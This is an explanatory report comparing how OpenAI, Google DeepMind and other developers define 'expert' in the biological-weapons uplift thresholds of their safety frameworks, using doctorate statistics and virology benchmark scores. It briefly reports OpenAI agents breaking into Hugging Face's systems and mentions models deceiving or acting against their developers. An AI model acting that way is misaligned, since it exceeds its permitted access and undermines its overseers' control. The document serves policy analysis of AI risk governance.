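# What "expert" means in the expert-uplift thresholds of frontier AI safety frameworks

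## What an expert-uplift threshold is

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, commits in advance to test for specific dangerous abilities and to take specific precautions if it finds them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By May 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also had frameworks. All six address the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

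Frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that, once reached, oblige the developer to apply stated safeguards or to stop. Thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe things a model might do on its own or might help someone do. Some depend on what the model enables a novice to do, while expert-uplift thresholds depend on what it enables an expert to do. OpenAI explains whom it means by a "novice" but not whom it means by an "expert".

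### How a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold

In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, compared capability thresholds with three alternatives. A company could cap the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. It could cap the risk itself, for example by setting a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack, but nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably. Or it could write out attack scenarios and assess how far the model would advance each one, which ties the test to real harm but makes it hard to design. Capability thresholds became the most common choice for biology as a compromise, because they track risk better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk itself.

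OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for them in advance, called an "indicative threshold". When it wants firmer evidence, it adds slower work, such as laboratory studies, outside evaluations, or attempts by human specialists to get dangerous help from the model. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

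For example, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model scored 85.0% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, against an indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer so that safety training would not hide the model's capabilities. With refusals counted this way, the model passed the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it "High" in biology and chemistry, the lower of the company's two levels.

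A test score alone does not determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet Californian and European law, explains that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. Developers must therefore judge all the evidence together, and to do so they need some idea of who the threshold is about.

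### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is how much better a person can do with the model than without it. Suppose a shopkeeper filling in her tax return gets seven out of ten entries right using the official guide and a search engine, and nine when she also uses a chatbot. The uplift is two entries. The counterfactual is the return she would have filed without the chatbot, with seven correct entries. Without some estimate of the counterfactual, nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed to the final result.

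An accountant given the same chatbot would have got all ten entries right without it, so it gives her no uplift in accuracy, although she may finish hours sooner. It might also let her take on a harder job that she would otherwise have turned down, such as a merger across three tax systems. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the model, so a developer that writes a threshold in terms of uplift has to specify whose uplift it means and on what task.

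A threshold also has to specify what resources the person has without the model. OpenAI's threshold for novices compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic, in the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, used the online resources of 2023. Amazon and Meta compared their models with whatever else was publicly available at the time of the test. If a developer compares each new model only with the best tools already public, each increase in uplift can look small even as the total grows. Using a fixed year avoids this, but the comparison becomes more artificial as time passes. The Forum left open which baseline developers should use.

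The developers also have not settled how much uplift is enough to meet a threshold. They describe it as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that these terms leave each company to use its own judgement and make results hard to compare across companies.

### Novices and experts, known and novel threats

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since someone with no scientific schooling would not qualify. The person in Anthropic's May 2025 threshold had a basic background in science or engineering, funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialist expertise at the start. Amazon referred to someone who is not a subject-matter expert. Microsoft distinguished between low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert people. Where a company does not define "expert", readers have to infer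 the meaning mostly from the contrast with the novice, which shows that an expert has more than a basic background but not how much more.

The outcomes also divide into known threats, which are weapons or agents with a precedent, and novel threats, which have none. OpenAI bases its two levels on this difference. It associates High with terrorist attacks using known biological or chemical threats becoming more likely and more frequent. It associates Critical, the higher level, with a new kind of threat that could kill millions of people and against which society would have few defences.

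A threshold can pair a novice or an expert with a known or a novel threat, and developers use some of these four pairings more than others. OpenAI's High level concerns novices making known threats, as does the main biological threshold at most of the other companies, though the wording differs. OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts making novel threats, as do Microsoft's two upper levels. No threshold in the Forum's collection singles out novices making novel threats. Only Microsoft's Medium level, the lowest that the Forum lists for that company, explicitly concerns experts making known threats.

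Thresholds pair experts with novel threats on the assumption that experts could already produce many known threats without help. If so, a model that helps them with a known threat adds little to the danger, and only help with a new one would be a large gain. The lowest tier of OpenAI's governance framework fits this reasoning. It includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower the barriers they face, alongside models that offer little more than a search engine. The assumption is safer for some experts than for others, because a person can know a field thoroughly without ever having made anything like a weapon.

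Similar level names can refer to different thresholds at different companies. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but its biological threshold in the Forum's collection concerned a "low-resourced actor", which makes it closer to OpenAI's High level than to OpenAI's Critical level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. Microsoft's Critical level covers both an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat and a low-skilled person with a known one.

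### What follows when a model crosses High or Critical

OpenAI's obligations begin at different points depending on whether it classifies a model as High or Critical. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model also needs security controls during development, but OpenAI may continue training it while preparing the safeguards.

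At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The company also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The reasoning is that a model this capable is dangerous inside the company too, because an employee or an intruder could misuse it, or the model could act against its developers' intentions.

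OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

No model had reached Critical when OpenAI wrote this text in April 2025, and the company expected to revise the framework before one did. The first case was in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It had also held back some larger training runs for future versions, restarting the main one on 28 August.

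The threshold caused only part of that delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, the episode gives a rough idea of the effect of a Critical rating, which was weeks of delayed work followed by a release with tighter limits on the most dangerous abilities, rather than an indefinite stop.

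The revision that OpenAI had expected to make first was still under way. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on it in August. In late October, when OpenAI rated another model Critical in cybersecurity, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still used the April 2025 version's definition of that level.

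The line between High and Critical in biology already matters for GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI built for experts. The model runs on the same weights, the internal parameters that determine a model's behaviour, as GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical in cybersecurity and as High in biology and chemistry. It could move up to Critical in biology because of what it lets an expert do or because of work it completes with no human involved. Early customers of the GPT-Rosalind line included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, and OpenAI supplies the new version only to organisations it has approved.

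### What the developers agree on

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' frameworks and found that they used small variations on one core threshold. A model meets this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum called this "non-expert uplift" and described it as an emerging consensus, based on the six frameworks and on discussions with specialists from universities, industry and government.

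The Forum warned that information from a model that crosses this threshold may not be enough to produce a weapon, because a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. It advised developers to treat the threshold mainly as a signal for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

The Forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people. Several companies also thought it important to know when a model could help highly skilled people, perhaps in small groups or moderately resourced state programmes, to develop a novel or highly dangerous weapon. The Forum defined "high-skilled" in passing as having doctorate-level education in a relevant field. It listed five abilities that could indicate a model had reached the non-expert threshold, including expert-level scientific reasoning and independent biological research, but gave no such list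 for the expert threshold. It left other threat models to future work.

The consensus dates from the spring of 2025 and is the industry's account of itself, because the Forum represents the companies whose frameworks it compared. But an industry body has an incentive to report agreement, so its admission that it found little agreement about experts is more credible.

"Expert" could mean at least three things: a person with a doctorate in a relevant science, a scientist with long hands-on laboratory experience, or a specialist whose training or work covers the steps particular to a weapon. There is also the question of whether the model must give that person a new ability or only help them reach a result sooner that they could already achieve without it.

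## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written about experts

Experts feature less in the later versions of both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. OpenAI mentioned experts at three risk levels in 2023 and at one in 2025, without explaining at any of these levels who counts as an expert. In May 2024, Google DeepMind described an expert as someone with a doctorate. Less than nine months later, it dropped its expert level and began to describe attackers by their resources instead.

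### OpenAI's beta version, December 2023

In its first framework, which it called a beta, OpenAI (2023) graded each kind of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, every level except Low mentioned experts. A model reached Medium if it gave meaningfully better help to "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" who wanted to create a known threat. It reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, and Critical if that novel threat was also highly dangerous. OpenAI measured "highly dangerous" against Class A agents, a category from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that it associated with high mortality and easy transmission.

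High and Critical also had clauses about less skilled people. A model was rated High if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat, and Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known threat. OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training, but gave no example of an expert.

The expert OpenAI had in mind at Medium seems to be someone who knows the science but has not done weapons-related work. The best evidence is the wording of the threshold. "Existing" implies that the person was an expert before using the model. "CBRN-related advanced fields" covers many people, because a field can be related to these threats even if hardly anyone in it has worked on weapons. A university microbiologist would presumably qualify. OpenAI also listed things the model might add, including supplier information and tacit knowledge,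 which is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. An expert who needs a model for those things does not already have them.

OpenAI considered the risk at this level limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". The point about expertise is the counterfactual argument again. Reputation is a separate argument, which OpenAI did not elaborate on, but it suggests that experts have a career and a good name to lose. A scientist whose laboratory has just dismissed him may have the same knowledge and much less to lose, so reputation would be less reassuring in his case.

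OpenAI allowed itself to release a model if its risk rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and to keep developing it if that rating was High or below. It could therefore release a model that helped experts create known threats, but if a model helped them create even a weak novel threat, OpenAI could not release it until safeguards had lowered the rating. OpenAI was this strict because it saw a weak novel threat as an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences may not exist. It called all its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

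### Version 2, April 2025

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI introduced the framework's second version and promised a sharper focus and clearer operational guidance. The new biological and chemical thresholds no longer include the expert clauses at Medium and High. They mention an expert only at Critical, which a model reaches if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector".

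OpenAI wrote in its change log that it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. That is consistent with the beta, in which Medium did not stop a release. Removing Medium changed no obligation, but it left OpenAI without the label it would have used to record that a model helped experts with known threats. This loss matters most for models that only make experts faster.

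OpenAI probably dropped the expert clause from High because it redefined the two levels it kept so that a novel threat no longer belongs at High. But the biological clause at Critical requires the threat to be highly dangerous as well as novel. A model that lets an expert develop a novel but weak threat therefore meets neither threshold now, although it would have been High in 2023.

OpenAI thus gave up the early warning it had wanted in the beta. Two commitments partly replace it. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and will treat a model with extreme caution if it forecasts that the model will reach Critical. These commitments rely on OpenAI forecasting well, whereas the old clause depended on something the model could already do.

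OpenAI was more specific about other people in the same thresholds. It defined a novice, and it described the High level for AI self-improvement by comparison with a "mid-career research engineer". In the biological clause at Critical, it kept the comparison with a Class A agent, which gives readers some idea of how dangerous the threat must be, but it offered no similar comparison for the expert.

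The omission matters for testing because OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of an AI model. To imitate that adversary, a tester needs to know whether to recruit people who have just finished a doctorate or people who have run a laboratory for twenty years. OpenAI's separate threat models, which its Safety Advisory Group approves, may well describe the expert in detail. If they do, outsiders still cannot compare the company's ratings with the description.

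One of OpenAI's general conditions slightly narrows the meaning of "expert". The company tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning the actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. If the same condition applies to the Critical clause, the expert must be someone who could not already develop a highly dangerous novel threat on those terms. This would exclude the few people, if any, who already could, but still include everyone else from a new graduate to the head of a large research group.

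Version 2 also covers fewer sciences. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, so a nuclear physicist could be the expert in the beta but not in the current Critical clause. A chemist could be the expert in both, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. It would therefore be more likely to miss a model that helped only expert chemists.

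### The governance framework of May 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. When it published the framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Consistent with this, Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical clause about experts, and Tier 2 repeats its High clause about novices.

OpenAI also mentioned experts in Tier 1, the lowest, which includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". It is unclear whether "minor" also applies to "lowers barriers". If it doesn't, Tier 1 includes even a large reduction in barriers. If it does, a model that greatly lowered barriers for experts would belong in a higher tier, but neither higher tier covers experts who want to create known threats. The beta ranked this kind of help for experts one level above a model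 that was no more useful than a textbook or a search engine, but both are now in Tier 1.

OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include general information that "requires expert interpretation to be actionable". The reasoning seems to be that information is less dangerous if only an expert can use it. That is sensible when the concern is novices, but it isn't reassuring when the person asking is an expert.

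Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI distinguishes between grades of expert. Its tiers for loss of control, which concern models that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down, compare a model first with "an expert human" and then with "the most expert humans". These tiers use experts to measure the model's own ability, as Anthropic does in CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI does not make this distinction among the experts a model might help.

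The expert clause also appears alongside two different definitions of serious harm. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. The difference may have little practical effect at this level, since a threat comparable to a Class A agent could exceed both thresholds.

The table shows where OpenAI has placed a model according to whom it helps and with what.

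| What the model makes possible | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Governance framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert creates a known threat | Medium | No level | Tier 1 |
| An expert develops a novel threat that is not highly dangerous | High | No level | No clear tier |
| An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |
| A person with basic training creates a known threat | High | High | Tier 2 |
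| A person with no training creates a known threat | Critical | High, by implication | Tier 2, by implication |

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dates from December 2023, and according to Constantin, OpenAI had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

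In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. It wanted stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Neither the break-in nor the evidence involved biology, so OpenAI could finish the rewrite without changing the clause about experts.

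As of December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its April 2025 framework, so that wording is probably still in force. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still referred readers to that framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, monitors them inside the company and protects against misuse after release.

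### Google DeepMind's definition, May 2024

Google DeepMind (2024) included two biological thresholds in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reached one if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and the other if it could significantly enable "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" to develop novel threats that could cause a high-severity incident.

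The "i.e." makes the doctorate the definition of an expert, where "e.g." would have made it only an example. The definition is still incomplete, because Google DeepMind did not name a field, though the context implies a biological one, or explain what counts as "above" a doctorate. A doctorate may also be a poor guide to what someone can do in a laboratory. But a tester could at least have used this definition to decide whom to recruit, which is not possible with OpenAI's wording.

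Google DeepMind gave separate reasons for its non-expert and expert thresholds. Non-experts lacked the knowledge to develop many harmful agents, and a model might supply it. With experts, the concern was that very few agents can cause harm on an exceptional scale, and that a model might help someone discover others or enhance the existing ones. The company thought this could make a very severe attack "or accident" more likely. Because it included accidents, the concern also covered well-meaning researchers who created something dangerous in the course of ordinary work.

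Google DeepMind described several levels of security and of restriction on use, but left matching them to each threshold, including the expert one, for later. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025.

### How the expert level disappeared

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the expert level in version 2.0, published on 4 February. It replaced both biological thresholds with a single one for all CBRN threats. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols (procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses) and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 2.0 also removed the distinction between known and novel threats.

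Google gave no reason for removing experts. The closest it came was a remark at the end of the framework that it had updated its thresholds and the threat models behind them (Google DeepMind, 2025). In a footnote, it did explain that it had deleted its old threshold for autonomous models because a new section on misalignment covered most of it. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied the new version, Google DeepMind listed three main changes, which concerned security, the procedure for safeguards, and models that deceive their developers. It had already used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0, but did not report whether it had tested that model against the expert threshold.

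Google may have started to write about actors' resources because of its new emphasis on security. Version 2.0 was the first to recommend a level of security for each threshold, to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. Google took its scale from RAND, an American research institute, and recommended level 2 for the CBRN threshold, partly because actors with few resources are unlikely to manage such a theft. Resources, unlike a doctorate in biology, help indicate whether an attacker could steal the weights. But the emphasis on security does not explain why Google gave up the expert threshold, which it could have kept and paired with a stricter level of security.

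Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released on 22 September 2025, extended the threshold to "low to medium resourced actors" who receive uplift "in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm at severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that most needed rigorous governance, but they did not mention experts. The new wording is harder for outsiders to apply than the old because it depends on reference scenarios that the framework does not include.

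Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, kept this wording and added a lower threshold, the CBRN Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Both thresholds concern low to medium resourced actors and differ only in how much harm could result. Google's two biological thresholds in 2024 had differed in who the person was and whether the threat was new. The glossary in version 3.1 defines neither "expert" nor "resourced". The framework now mentions experts only as people who help Google assess its models.

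Google DeepMind's page about the framework still listed version 3.1 as the newest in late July 2026, and no later version is known. The company has published a new version every seven to nine months, so another could appear around the end of the year. The remaining CBRN threshold is still called "level 1", which leaves room for a higher one about experts.

### What changes when resources replace expertise

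In 2024 Google DeepMind would have counted an unemployed biologist with a doctorate but no savings or laboratory as an expert, and a rich businessman who had never studied science as a non-expert. In 2026 it would count the biologist as a low-resourced actor, and the businessman would probably have too much money to fall under either threshold.

| Person | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 3.1 (2026) |
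|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, little money | Expert threshold, novel threats | Covered |
| Doctorate, ample money | Expert threshold, novel threats | Not covered |
| No scientific training, little money | Non-expert threshold, known threats | Covered |
| No scientific training, ample money | Non-expert threshold, known threats | Not covered |

For many models the change would make no difference. A threshold classifies a model rather than its users, so once a model crosses it, the safeguards apply to everyone who uses it. Advice that helps a person with little money will usually help a richer one too, so Google's wording can leave out the rich and still cover most models that would help them.

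The exception is a model that helps only people with good facilities. Software that interprets wind-tunnel measurements is valuable to an aircraft manufacturer but useless to a hobbyist without a wind tunnel, so testing it only on hobbyists would show little benefit. Similarly, a model might give substantial help to a well-funded team of scientists working on something new, but none to a person working alone on a small budget. Such a model could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without reaching either of Google's CBRN thresholds.

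There is a reasonable case for Google's approach. Money pays for equipment, time and staff, which a degree doesn't provide. The businessman could also try to make up for his lack of expertise by hiring the biologist, but that would be slow and carry some risk, because he would have to find someone both competent and willing, and anyone he approached could report him.

Who meets the threshold also depends on what Google means by resources. The unemployed biologist has few if resources are only money and equipment. She has more than the table suggests if they include knowledge and skilled colleagues, and the definition then still depends partly on expertise. The reference scenarios may settle this, since each needs a person with a particular level of training, budget and amount of time. One could easily involve a trained scientist with a modest budget, especially since Google extended the threshold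 to medium-resourced actors. In that case Google may still be testing for help to experts, but nobody outside the company can tell from the framework how skilled those experts are.

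## The expert as someone with a doctorate

Taken literally, the "PhD or above" that Google DeepMind used in 2024 covers everyone with a research doctorate. American universities awarded 58,131 of these degrees in 2024, including 719 in history and 92 in dance, drama and theatre, according to *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Even if it is limited to biologists, the definition leaves much unspecified.

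### What "PhD or above" leaves open

A tester who asked only for biologists would recruit many people without relevant training and miss some who have it. In 2024 more people earned doctorates in neuroscience (1,238) than in microbiology and immunology (1,092), and another 1,154 earned them in ecology, evolution and epidemiology. Few of the ecologists would know much about growing viruses. Some people with more relevant training have degrees in fields that NCSES lists outside biology, such as biomedical engineering or chemical biology.

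The definition also sets no limit on the age of the degree. According to NCSES's *Biological and biomedical sciences research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, the median biologist who finished a doctorate in 2024 was 30.4 years old, and so could count as an expert for another 35 years of working life. Someone who left research at 32 to become a patent lawyer would still count as an expert at 60, however much the field's methods had changed.

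Medical degrees are harder to classify. An infectious-disease physician may understand how an illness spreads better than most biologists do, yet never have run an experiment. American physicians hold a doctorate of medicine, which is a professional degree, while most British physicians qualify with bachelor's degrees, so a rule that counted medical doctorates would treat physicians with similar training differently. The words "or above" don't resolve this, because few universities award anything higher than a PhD, and Google DeepMind may have meant later career stages, such as a professorship.

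The definition also doesn't require the holder to have worked in a laboratory. Some biologists write their whole thesis at a computer.

### Why a developer might use it anyway

A doctorate is easy to check, because the university can confirm it and the thesis is usually public. Two companies that each recruit 20 people with doctorates in virology will have roughly similar groups, which makes their results easier to compare. A recruiter has much less basis for judging whether someone is "skilled" or "experienced".

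A better argument for the doctorate is that expert thresholds mostly concern novel threats, and earning a doctorate requires producing something new and defending it before specialists. Few other common qualifications require that. A good technician may repeat difficult procedures for years without having to design a new one.

The weakness of this definition is that doctoral research usually concerns one narrow problem. The median biologist in the class of 2024 had spent 5.8 years in a doctoral programme. Someone who has done that is an authority on, say, one protein in one family of viruses. They have probably also learned how to pick up a neighbouring subject, but the doctorate doesn't show that they have done so.

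Testers seem to know this, because they rarely rely on the degree alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests on that model, reports that 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory work provided the human score on a test about published laboratory procedures. For another test, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves, and it required a doctorate in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering. In each case OpenAI added to the doctorate a condition that Google DeepMind's definition lacks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, similarly introduced three of its own assessors by giving their doctorates and their combined 36 years of hands-on work.

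### How many people have one

The NCSES figures come from an annual census of people who earn research doctorates at accredited American institutions (Cavagnini, *NSF Releases 2020 Survey of Earned Doctorates*, 2021). The census presumably excludes ordinary medical degrees. The number of doctorate recipients falls quickly as the field is defined more narrowly.

| Field | US research doctorates, 2024 | Share of biology doctorates |
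|---|---|---|
| All fields | 58,131 | |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 9,797 | 100% |
| Microbiology and immunology | 1,092 | 11% |
| Virology | 91 | 0.9% |

The virology figure undercounts new virologists, because many people who study viruses take degrees in general microbiology (258 in 2024) or in microbiology and immunology combined (282). But even if all of them had worked on viruses, the three groups together would total 631, or about 6% of that year's biology doctorates. The virology figure also varies from year to year, and was 123 in 2022.

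NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*, which groups the fields slightly differently, allows a rough estimate of how many people hold such a degree. It lists 5,371 biology doctorates for 1994, 9,700 for 2024, and a figure for every fifth year in between. Linear interpolation gives a total of about 230,000 over the whole period. Most of these people are probably still of working age. If virology's recent share of just over 1% held throughout, between 2,000 and 3,000 of them have a doctorate in virology.

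These totals leave out anyone who trained abroad, and they include people who have since left the United States or given up science. Still, "an expert" in a threshold could refer to a few thousand Americans or a couple of hundred thousand, depending on whether the definition names a subfield.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test shows

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) provides some of the best evidence of how much practical knowledge a tester can expect from someone with the right doctorate. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work with viruses, and many are about why an experiment has gone wrong. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

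OpenAI, which uses the test on its own models, says that "PhD-level virologists, including PhD candidates" wrote the questions. Candidates have not finished their doctorates, so some of the people who wrote this test for experts did not meet Google DeepMind's definition of an expert.

SecureBio then recruited 36 virology experts to set a human baseline. Each answered questions matched to their own area of virology. Their average score was 22.1%, and only about eight of them scored 30.8% (the 78th percentile) or higher.

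These scores greatly understate how much the experts knew, because a person gets credit for a question only by picking out every true statement, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a question with seven statements right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷), which is close to the real average. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right about one time in 16, and one with ten statements about one time in 1,000. The experts still made at least one mistake on most questions.

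SecureBio has since built other tests, with similar results. The human scores for the last three tests in the table below come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives them only as upper limits. The model scores are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Test | Who set the human score | Human score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
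|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology experts | Mean 22.1% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Expert biologists, on questions matched to their fields | Median below 33% | About 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Expert biologists, on questions matched to their fields | Median below 31% | 66.5% |
| World-Class Biology | PhD-level biologists | Mean below 14% | About 68% |

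Of these tests, World-Class Biology gives the best evidence on whether a doctorate is a good criterion for expertise. People answer in their own words, so the all-or-nothing choice between statements can't explain the low scores. SecureBio wrote the questions to draw on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and most biologists with doctorates did not have it. When SecureBio ran the test on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, the model outscored every human expert but one, who had answered only two questions, both from their own field. Two questions are too few to prove anything, but one would expect this result if expertise at this level is very narrow.

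A firmer conclusion would require the same people's scores on questions inside and outside their specialities. SecureBio matches questions to people's specialities, which suggests it expects their knowledge not to carry over very far. The tests also measure what someone knows when they take them, and a good researcher with a year to prepare might do much better.

Models now score well above the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 got 52.0%, more than any of the experts, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-6 Astra then got 57.8% with refused questions left out, the highest score SecureBio had seen by September. In OpenAI's own run, which counted refusals as wrong, it got 55.8%.

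Companies other than OpenAI and Google also have models that do this well. Reflection AI tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download, using the 107 questions without images from a revised version of the test. Human experts had scored 21.1% on these questions. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%.

If "expert" means a virologist with a doctorate, the typical expert gets most of these questions wrong and could get better answers from a free model. This weakens the idea that someone with a relevant doctorate has little to learn from a model, although none of these tests shows that a person works better in the laboratory with a model's help.

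### Two people the definition handles badly

It would not be unusual for a computational biologist to have a first degree in mathematics, a thesis on software for comparing genomes and no experience of handling samples. In 2024, 736 people earned American doctorates in bioinformatics, biostatistics or computational biology, and according to NCSES only 35.1% of them had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field. Among microbiologists and immunologists, the figure was 82.2%.

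The criterion "PhD or above" includes people who have a doctorate but little laboratory experience. Such a person might be less useful at a laboratory bench than one of OpenAI's novices, who could have taken a practical course as an undergraduate. A test of how well a model helps people fix failed experiments could show a large improvement for this person because they started with so little practical skill, and a tester might report the improvement as uplift to an expert.

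He should still count to some extent, though. All four tests that OpenAI now uses for its Critical level in biology require a model to predict experimental results from data, such as how a change to a protein will affect its function. OpenAI treats this as a stand-in for the ability to design something new. Predicting results from data is much closer to his job than to the jobs of most people who work in a laboratory.

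A technician might have run experiments in a virology laboratory for fifteen years without taking a doctorate, and new doctoral students might come to her when their experiments fail. The definition would still put her in the same group as someone who has never been in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's 2024 thresholds covered non-experts only for known threats, so help that let her develop a novel threat would have met neither threshold.

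This would matter most with a model that is good at theory and design but poor at practical advice. Such a model might add little to what a researcher with a doctorate already knows, while giving the technician most of what she lacks. A developer that tested it only on people with doctorates would miss how much it helps the technician.

OpenAI's rule for its group of 19, a doctorate plus more than a year of laboratory work, would have excluded both of these people. A developer could include the technician by adding "or equivalent experience", as employers often do in job advertisements. It would then have to decide for itself what kind of work counts and how many years of it equal a doctorate, because no university can certify either.

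## The expert as an experienced laboratory scientist

A technician with fifteen years at the bench has skills that no university certifies. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, and several scholars of weapons programmes believe that most would-be makers of biological weapons have failed more for lack of it than for lack of information. If they are right, "expert" in a threshold should mean someone with long practice; otherwise, practice is a poor guide to who could do harm.

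### What tacit knowledge is

The idea of tacit knowledge owes most to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cook who turns a fish when the pan sounds right would struggle to write down what she is listening for. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, described tacit knowledge as something people carry in themselves rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes another of their definitions, knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the dispute is about whether the knowledge cannot be written down or just hasn't been, since in the second case somebody could still write it down and a model could then pass it on.

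*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) explains how the sociologist Harry Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge apply to biology. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but the people who have it can't find the words, don't want to share it or have never had a practical reason to. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill learned by trial and error or by working beside someone skilled. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Specialists from different disciplines who work together for long enough can do things none of them could do alone.

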